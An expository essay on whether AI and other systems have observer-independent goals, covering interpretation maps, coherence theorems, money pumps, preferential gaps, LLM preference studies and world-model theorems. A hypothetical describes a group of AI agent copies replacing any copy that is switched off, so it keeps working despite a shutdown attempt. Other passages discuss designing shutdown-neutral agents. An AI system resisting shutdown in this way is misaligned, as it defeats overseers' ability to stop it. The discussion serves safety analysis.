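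Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the observer needs a rule beyond fit to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer might accept only simple goals, or only goals that help predict behaviour.

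*Adaptivity* depends on which changes in behaviour count. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese adapts in the sense that it does different things in different situations, but not in the sense that it learns a new rule.

These arguments are not equally strong. A person with a stick and a person without one are different systems. They also differ in weight, but that doesn't make weight relative to an observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone. On the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite conclusions in some cases, so in other cases every plausible set may lead to the same conclusion. The disagreement about adaptivity disappears once both sides say whether they mean "responds to its situation" or "changes its rule". The argument about goals is the hardest to answer, because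 people who agree on every definition can still disagree about which explanations are worth having.

### Relative to a frame, but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a reference frame "arbitrary", but this doesn't follow from frame-dependence, as velocity shows. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h. Her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither is her "real" velocity. But a measurement of 40 km/h from the ground would be wrong. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, and everyone agrees on when she will reach the front of the carriage. Her velocity relative to the ground is also the same whether or not anyone is there to observe it.

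Agency could be relative to a frame of reference, as speed is. "The thermostat is an agent" would then be incomplete until a frame is specified, like "she is moving at 5 km/h", and each completed version would be objectively true or false. To show that the verdict is arbitrary in any stronger sense, Abel and colleagues would also have to show that nothing favours one frame over another. They leave open how to choose a frame but suggest that predictive power might be a way to do it, as Dennett's work implies.

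Physicists can say exactly what a frame of reference is and how to convert a velocity from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues do not yet give a mathematical definition of an agency frame, which they describe as a natural next step, so when two people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, there is no formula for deriving one verdict from the other.

### Beliefs that have to add up

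Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor, among others, have made part of this view precise. Their 2021 paper, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, considers a machine whose internal state changes when it receives an input. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies a model of how some hidden feature of the world produces the inputs, and an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden feature in the form of probabilities.

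An interpretation is *consistent* if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever an input *s* moves the machine to a new state, the probability that the new state assigns to a hypothesis *h* must be

P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s),

where P(h) is the probability that the old state assigned to *h*.

One of their examples is a machine with three states, which we can picture as the clockwork toy with a smell sensor. It begins in the state Start. A smell from the left moves it to state L, and a smell from the right moves it to state R. The hidden feature is which side the cheese is on, and the observer's model is that the smell always comes from that side. We added the last column of the table, the toy's action, to their example.

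| State | Next state after a smell from the left | Next state after a smell from the right | Attributed probability that the cheese is on the left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | R | 50% | Stay put |
| L | L | Any | 100% | Go left |
| R | Any | R | 0% | Go right |

At Start, a smell from the left should raise the probability of "left" to (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1, which is what the map assigns to L. Under the model, a smell from the right is impossible while the toy is in L. Bayes' rule is undefined after an impossible event, so the toy can go to any state. The interpretation is therefore consistent, but not every interpretation would be. If the smell never misleads, an observer can't consistently say that the toy is only 70 percent sure in state L.

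Other interpretations are also consistent. If we say the toy is 90 percent sure of "left" at Start, the calculation becomes (1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), which is also 1. Any other starting probability works too, so this small machine has infinitely many consistent interpretations.

Taking actions into account might narrow down the possible interpretations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal to the interpretation, in the form of rewards, and require every action to be the best one given the attributed beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made without seeing the whole situation.) Suppose each step towards the cheese earns 1 point, each step away loses 4, staying put earns 0, and the smell arrives whatever the toy does. If the toy is 50 percent sure of "left" at Start, going left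 earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 points on average, so it should stay put. If it is 90 percent sure, going left earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, so it should move at once. The toy stays put, which rules out the 90 percent interpretation.

The observer can bring that interpretation back by changing the goal. If a step away from the cheese loses 10 points, going left at 90 percent is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and staying put is best again. A confident toy with a large penalty for mistakes behaves exactly like an unsure toy with a smaller one. The observer can also replace the cheese with a cat. If the model is that the smell always comes from the side opposite the cat, and the toy scores points for moving away from the cat, every number stays the same.

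A cat need not be in the building, because Biehl and Virgo require the attributed beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so only the machine's own workings matter. They define an agent as a machine *together with* an interpretation of this kind, so the machine alone is not an agent. Someone who knew what was on the grid would rule out the cat, but only by relying on facts about the toy's surroundings. Virgo and colleagues similarly allow that a designer's intentions or a history of natural selection might favour one interpretation.

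Another of their examples, a counter that keeps separate tallies of two inputs such as heads and tails, produces a larger disagreement. One observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. Another can interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule at every step. If the counter starts with no preference and then records twenty heads in a row, the first observer will say it expects another head with probability 21/22, or about 95 percent, and the second will say 75 percent. Unlike Brown and Jones, who made different predictions about Ella, these two observers agree about everything the counter will do and disagree only about what it believes.

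### How much the machine decides

The machine limits the observer's choices. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input could move a finite-state machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones, which assign the same belief to every state. A toy this noisy can't be consistently interpreted as having a belief about cheese that changes with the smell. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) compare this project to earlier work on what it takes for a physical system to compute. The consistency condition resembles Chalmers's answer to the wall example, because it covers every input the machine could receive, not only those it did receive.

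An observer who looks only at behaviour is less constrained. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system by an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has some permissible description, though it may be trivial. For example, an observer can always describe a predictable system as believing that any departure from what it actually does would make success permanently impossible. They doubt that such descriptions are very useful, but say that their framework cannot yet rank descriptions.

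Their work also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose someone needs to warn a friend and can't tell whether her first message arrived. If only one warning needs to get through, she should act as if the first message was lost, even if it probably arrived, because if it did arrive, she has already succeeded. An observer who knew only her later behaviour could reasonably say that she believes the message was lost. Their framework always permits beliefs that update in this way, on the assumption that success has not yet happened.

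Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain why some of these descriptions seem empty. They prove that whenever a system keeps itself or its environment within some target range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This applies even to a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" never change and we learn nothing about how it works by interpreting it this way. A detective is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change with each clue and her next action depends on them. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly *intertwined* with her environment and place many systems of interest between her and the doorstop.

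On their account, the observer chooses the system's boundary, goal and method. But they say that "the choice is not arbitrary", because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. They also suggest removing the dependence on the observer by studying every possible choice at once. The complete set of consistent interpretations would then be as objective as the machine's wiring, just as a table of the passenger's velocity in every frame would be. This set might not help someone who wants to know what a machine's goal is, since for the clockwork toy it includes both finding cheese and avoiding a cat.

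*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) argues that this approach leaves out how such systems come to regulate anything. The paper distinguishes the variables that an observer uses to summarise a system from those that the system produces and uses itself. *E. coli* bacteria, for example, respond to warmth by turning down their genes for respiration before oxygen runs short. If warmth stops predicting a shortage, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. Temperature therefore has a role in how the bacteria regulate themselves that doesn't depend on an observer.

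This gives observers a reason to prefer interpretations whose variables have some function inside the system. But Horibe and Suzuki's account still depends partly on the observer, because it defines agency partly by how much of the system's organisation the observer's model fails to capture. They also separate organisms, which generate their own goals, from artificial systems, whose goals people assign. This is close to Searle's distinction between people and thermostats, but they base theirs on self-regulation rather than on the intrinsic content of minds, as Searle does.

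### Where a group of AI agents begins and ends

The choice of boundary has practical consequences when many AI agents work together. Suppose a company gives a software project to a thousand running copies of one language model, which divide up the work, send one another messages and replace any copy that stops. If each copy is an agent, the messages are its actions and observations, and its goal may be only to finish one small piece of code. If the group is the agent, the messages are part of its internal workings, and its goal is to finish the project. The developer trained and probably tested the model itself, the set of numbers that all the copies share, but the model does nothing until someone runs a copy. An engineer who switches off one copy and meets no resistance might conclude that the agent accepts being shut down. That conclusion is true of the copy but not of the group, which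 starts a replacement and carries on. Someone who needs to stop the project therefore has to draw the boundary around the group.

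## The realist case from coherence theorems

An observer can often explain the same behaviour with several different goals, as with the clockwork toy that might be finding cheese or avoiding a cat. Realists think something besides the observer narrows the options. Anything that wants something can waste its resources, and they argue that a system that wastes nothing must behave as if it had consistent goals, whoever is watching. Their argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

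### From preferences to utilities

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which give each outcome with a known probability. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise at any other odds.
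- *Continuity*: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. This average is the lottery's *expected utility*.

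Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to an olive and an olive to nothing. We can give cheese a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the mouse is indifferent between getting an olive for sure and a 60 percent chance of cheese, the olive's utility is 0.6. We can now predict choices that nobody has observed. The mouse should prefer a 70 percent chance of cheese to the olive, and it should be indifferent between a 50 percent chance of the olive and a 30 percent chance of cheese, since both are worth 0.3.

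### Paying to go in circles

The theorem gives no reason to expect any real system to satisfy the axioms. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) offers one, using the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Yudkowsky's version involves only a single penny, but suppose she starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and $10, and would pay $1 for each swap to a slice she prefers.

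| Trade | Slice she now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap pineapple for onion | Onion | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $7 |

She preferred what she got in each trade, yet she has the same slice as before and $3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Her strategy is *dominated*, which means that another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) is better in some way she cares about and worse in none. No utility function fits her preferences, because the number for onion would have to be higher than itself.

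Breaking Independence can also cost money. In an adaptation of an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, so Independence requires the same answer to both. Yudkowsky imagines a person with these preferences, a switch that selects between the two options, and a coin toss that decides whether she plays. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the toss lets her play, she pays another penny to move it back.

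She loses the second penny only because she reconsiders after the toss. If she had stuck to her plan, she would have paid one penny for the gamble she wanted when she made the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop Independence without becoming exploitable. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), who defends the axioms with money pumps, argues against relying on this kind of resolve to stick to a plan.

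The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to cases where nobody states the odds, by deriving an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. On Savage's approach, she thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent, assuming $100 is worth the same to her in any weather. If it is worth twice as much when it rains, perhaps because she will need taxis, the same choice implies a probability of only about 18 percent. An observer who uses Savage's method therefore has to assume something about her values to infer her beliefs.

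*Dutch book* arguments, which are money pumps for beliefs, support the rules of probability more directly. Yudkowsky describes someone who thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. If she is offered 0.8 apples for heads and 0.8 for tails, she values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She will therefore trade a whole apple for an offer that is certain to give her only 0.8.

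Many people also avoid bets with unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests they think red is more likely than black. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions such people will give up something they could have kept for free.

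### Goals as an attractor

Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator shows why realists find coherence theorems significant. The administrator has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he paid for the transplant but not the machine, swapping them would save two more lives and leave him with an extra $900,000. If no such swap would help, his choices fit some fixed price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. For example, he might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse everything that costs more than $600,000.

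Robert may never have thought about the price of a life, and the idea may offend him. Yudkowsky says the argument does not prove that Robert has a number in his head. But anyone who examined the hospital's accounts would find the same range of prices, and any other administrator who wasted no lives would also have a price. Robert's choices are consistent because he succeeds at saving lives, not because an observer wants a short description.

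Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. A machine may lack the computing power to make perfectly consistent choices. But if it is much more capable than people, it will probably remove any waste that they could notice, so to them it will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Realists can therefore describe goals as an attractor. A system may start with inconsistent preferences, but evolution, training or its own reflection removes the wasteful ones, and the system then behaves as if it had a consistent goal. Very different observers would then have good reason to describe it the same way.

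The argument does make coherence relative to whoever is trading with the system. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it, and the other amends this to "agent-like with respect to you". A cleverer trader might find trades that exploit it. But whether a given trader can exploit a given system is a fact about the two of them, just as it is a fact that one chess program can beat another.

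### A goal for every behaviour

All of this assumes that we know what counts as waste. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows how much depends on that assumption. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be the complete history up to some moment and *a* an action the robot could take next. Now define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

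If the robot runs for 1,000 steps, it scores 1 at every step, for a total of 1,000. A robot that did anything else even once would score at most 999, so the twitching robot is a perfect maximiser of U. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot does, so it also works for a thermostat, a rock or a chess program that always loses.

The pizza eater can be consistent too. If she cares about complete histories, the slice she ends up with is a different outcome from the slice she started with, because it came to her by a different route. She may think the round trip was worth $3. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to flying home, where the passenger ends up where she started with less money but the airline has not tricked her.

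If we allow utility functions over complete histories, we can never show that anything wastes resources. Everything then maximises some utility function, so maximising one can't be what distinguishes agents from rocks. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah, however, denies only that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. He treats the question of whether people are likely to build systems with goals as separate.

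### What the realist has to add

The realist could allow only utility functions over outcomes, such as which slice someone ends up with and how much money she has left. Paying $3 to keep the same slice is then wasteful again. But someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, and the restriction rules out preferences that people have. Someone who would rather earn $100 than steal it cares how she gets the money, and an observer who looked only at her bank balance would think her inconsistent.

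Requiring simple utility functions is another option. Shah's U contains everything the robot would do, so describing it saves nothing over listing the robot's behaviour. If the robot twitches left or right at random, a list of 1,000 twitches takes about 1,000 bits, and so does the part of U that covers them. "Win at chess", on the other hand, takes a few words and, together with the rules and a method of searching for moves, can predict much of what a strong player does over thousands of games. But a robot that alternates between left and right also has a simple goal, namely to alternate. To exclude it, the realist must also require that the goal predict the behaviour better or more briefly than a plain description such as "it alternates". This is very close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, and it leaves a small role for the observer, since the length of a description depends somewhat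 on the language. (MEG, the measure from the mouse example, avoids the trivial fit by considering only utility functions over variables that the researcher has specified.)

A better reply for the realist is that a system's origins often settle which outcomes matter. A developer who trains an AI to write software rewards it for code that passes tests, not for doing whatever it was going to do anyway. A system that goes in circles runs out of time and scores badly. Training has therefore favoured some outcomes over others before any observer describes the system. AI Impacts likewise holds that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, though it doesn't guarantee it. But besides coherence theorems, this reply needs a claim about what training and natural selection reward, which is the subject of selection theorems.

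### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, raises a different objection that applies even if everyone agrees on what the outcomes are. AI researchers had often written that, according to certain theorems, any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility risks pursuing a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument for expected utility, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

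Completeness is a substantial assumption because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album may still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one such gap can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

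There is a money pump for gaps too. Suppose she has the egg plus a dollar. She may be willing to swap them for the album, since she has no preference between the two options, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. She would end up a dollar poorer. But unlike the pizza eater, she doesn't prefer what she gets at either step, so her preferences don't require her to trade. Thornley proposes that she protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg plus a dollar for the album, she won't swap the album for the egg alone.

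He proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent goes down a path only if at least one outcome at the end is not worse than anything it gives up along the way. The policy allows that outcome when the agent gets there, and forbids only outcomes that are worse than something the agent gave up. If the agent preferred a forbidden outcome to the allowed one, then by transitivity the allowed one would also be worse than something it gave up, which contradicts the condition for taking the path.

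Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* does contain a money pump for Completeness, and his pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas AI researchers want to predict what advanced systems will be like. A system that follows the policy wouldn't lose money because its preferences are incomplete, so the threat of such losses gives us little reason to expect advanced systems to have complete preferences.

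This bears on whether people will be able to switch AI systems off. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent might lack a preference between being shut down earlier and later, and a small reward wouldn't create one.

John Wentworth defended a similar view in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined a system that would never trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, and saw nothing wrong with it. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a system with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Their example is two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer it.

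| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree beforehand that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the agreement they would get mushroom 40 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 30 percent. If the agreement moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, the new figures are 30, 30 and 40. Each gains 0.1 on average. If John and David stand for two parts of a single system, the system has improved its prospects by its own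 standards by making its preferences more complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences like these will tend to turn themselves into utility maximisers, which would undermine Thornley's proposal for shutdown.

The two arguments are largely compatible. Thornley shows how an agent with gaps can avoid losing what it had, while Wentworth and Lorell show how it might miss out on something better. Thornley's agent also knows which trades are coming, whereas John and David face random offers. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument is not fully rigorous. It requires the two parts to have the same beliefs about future offers, and to plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine what the system will end up wanting, because there may be many ways to fill the gaps.

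### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to test how coherent real AI systems are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first option. Then they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

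P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles like the pizza eater's occurred in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

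Shah's construction can't explain these results. The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, and two numbers per outcome predicted most of the choices the researchers sampled. But the researchers supplied the outcomes, and a model can give coherent answers without wanting anything. It could rank all 500 without cycles if it had learned how good people generally think each one is. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training data is a cause.

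In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For 100 of the original outcomes, they had another AI model write three better and three worse versions, which they checked with human reviewers and a further model. They then had each tested model compare all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given outcome and alternative if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

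| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. Even so, these models are far from random, because seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. The results cast doubt on the idea that coherence comes automatically with scale, at least within one family of models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did find that coherence grows with capability. That study examined models' choices instead of their stated preferences and covered a wider range of models than Mazeika and colleagues did. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and how much from the choice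 of test.

Realists also need the preferences to influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used in the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which cause an entry was written for preferred the entries for the high-ranked cause only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

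The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entries 76.8 percent of the time. The utilities predicted which of two outcomes a model would pick, but not how well it would work to bring one about. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good fit as evidence of a goal, although writing quality is only one possible sign of a goal. The models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. They may have wanted to prevent the harm, or training may have given them a habit of doing worse work whenever a request mentions something harmful.

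## The realist case from selection for competence

Realists can also argue from a system's performance rather than its preferences. Developers keep the AI systems that succeed at their tasks, and natural selection favors the animals that find food and avoid predators. If success across a wide enough range of tasks requires a certain internal structure, training and evolution will tend to produce that structure whether or not anyone is watching.

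Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme to look for results of this kind. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants such theorems to show what an agent's parts are (a utility function, say, or a world model), how those parts connect to one another and to the environment, and how they relate to the neurons or transistors the agent is made of.

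Wentworth counts coherence theorems as selection theorems, since a system that wastes resources will tend to lose out to one that doesn't. But they barely address the third question, and they assume that the agent interacts with the world only through well-defined bets. He hoped for theorems that fit real agents better, and suggested starting from examples in biology. For instance, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he asks whether something similar holds for agents in general.

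The newer theorems assume that a system achieves a certain level of success, rather than that its preferences satisfy certain axioms. This is an advantage because current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms, whereas we can measure how often a system completes its tasks.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest attempt to infer an internal model from good performance comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that anything that controls a system well has to model it. They thought this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since the brain regulates the body's interactions with its environment.

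Their theorem involves a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For a heating controller, these might be the weather, the heating setting and the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if the *entropy* of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

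The proof starts with a controller that responds to frost by choosing at random between two settings that produce different temperatures. Entropy falls when probabilities become more unequal, so the controller can lower it by choosing more often the setting whose temperature is more common overall. The best controller therefore produces only one temperature in any given weather. If several settings would produce that temperature, the simplest controller always uses the same one. Its setting is then a mathematical function of the weather, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by calling the controller a model of the weather.

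However, a function can have the same value everywhere. Suppose a cellar stays at 10 degrees in all weather when the heating is off. A controller that never turns the heating on keeps the temperature's entropy at zero, the lowest possible value. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this controller is a model of the weather, even though an inert object could do its job. Minimising entropy also requires only a constant temperature, so the controller succeeds even if the owner wants the cellar warmer.

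Conant and Ashby qualified their title by noting that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called these "unnecessarily complex". According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations and people still debate whether it shows what it claims.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by letting the observer attribute the model, so it still covers every regulator, even a doorstop, though the doorstop's model is trivial. A realist needs a theorem that excludes the doorstop, which has only one task and so has nothing to remember. Wentworth's "Gooder Regulator" theorem does this by giving the regulator many possible tasks and making it store information before it knows which one it will face. For example, a mouse that gets one look at a grid, and only later finds out whether it needs cheese, water or shelter, has to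 remember where all three are. If the tasks are varied enough that every difference in what the mouse could have learned matters to at least one of them, the mouse can't safely forget anything it learned.

### Why general agents need a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that agents competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

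Their environment has a finite number of states. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities. With accurate estimates, one could simulate the result of any course of action.

The agent is a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or". In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

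The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, but nothing about how it was trained, how it works inside or whether its preferences are consistent. Competence is measured by the agent's *failure rate*, which is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would repair the machine or find the engineer 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

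The proof turns goals into bets. Suppose pressing a lever opens a gate 70 percent of the time, and we want to work out this figure just by watching what a mouse does. (A real mouse would not understand the instructions, but the agents in the theorem accept any goal.) We give the mouse a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- It can step left, then press the lever five times and have the gate open *at most* three times.
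- It can step right, then press the lever five times and have the gate open *more than* three times.

The mouse can't influence the gate, so its first step commits it to one side of a bet. We then ask what it would do if we replaced three with other numbers.

| Threshold | Chance of at most this many openings | Chance of more | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Right |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | Right |
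| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | Right |
| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | Right |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | Left |

A mouse that always makes the better choice switches from right to left at a threshold of 4. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting a half from this threshold and dividing by the number of presses, which gives (4 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. The estimate is exact here partly by luck, since five presses allow only a few possible answers.

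The estimate is less reliable if the mouse is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.2, the mouse may already step left at a threshold of 3, because 47.2 percent is more than 0.8 × 52.8 percent. The estimate would then be 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.1, it still has to step right at that threshold, because 0.9 × 52.8 percent is slightly more than 47.2 percent.

For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

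√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each press uses two sub-goals (get to the lever and press it, then have the gate open or stay shut), and the first step uses one, so five presses need a depth of 11. If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)), or about 0.24, at depth 11, and at most about 0.075 at depth 101, which allows 50 presses. The table compares this agent with a very poor one, whose chance of success may be as low as a tenth of the best possible.

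| Goal depth | Presses | Largest error, failure rate 0.1 | Largest error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

Allowing an error of up to 0.71 rules out nothing, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. But even the poor agent must carry accurate information about the lever if its failure rate is no higher on long enough goals.

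The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the gate opens only once in a thousand presses, the largest error at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. So an agent can be very competent by this standard and still badly misjudge how often something unusual happens. This matters for anyone who hopes to use an AI system's world model to check whether its plans are safe, because the worst accidents are often unusual.

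### Short-sighted agents

The bound is useless at depth 1, where it would require dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether this was only a weakness of their proof, so they studied *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. They prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent reveals nothing about any particular probability.

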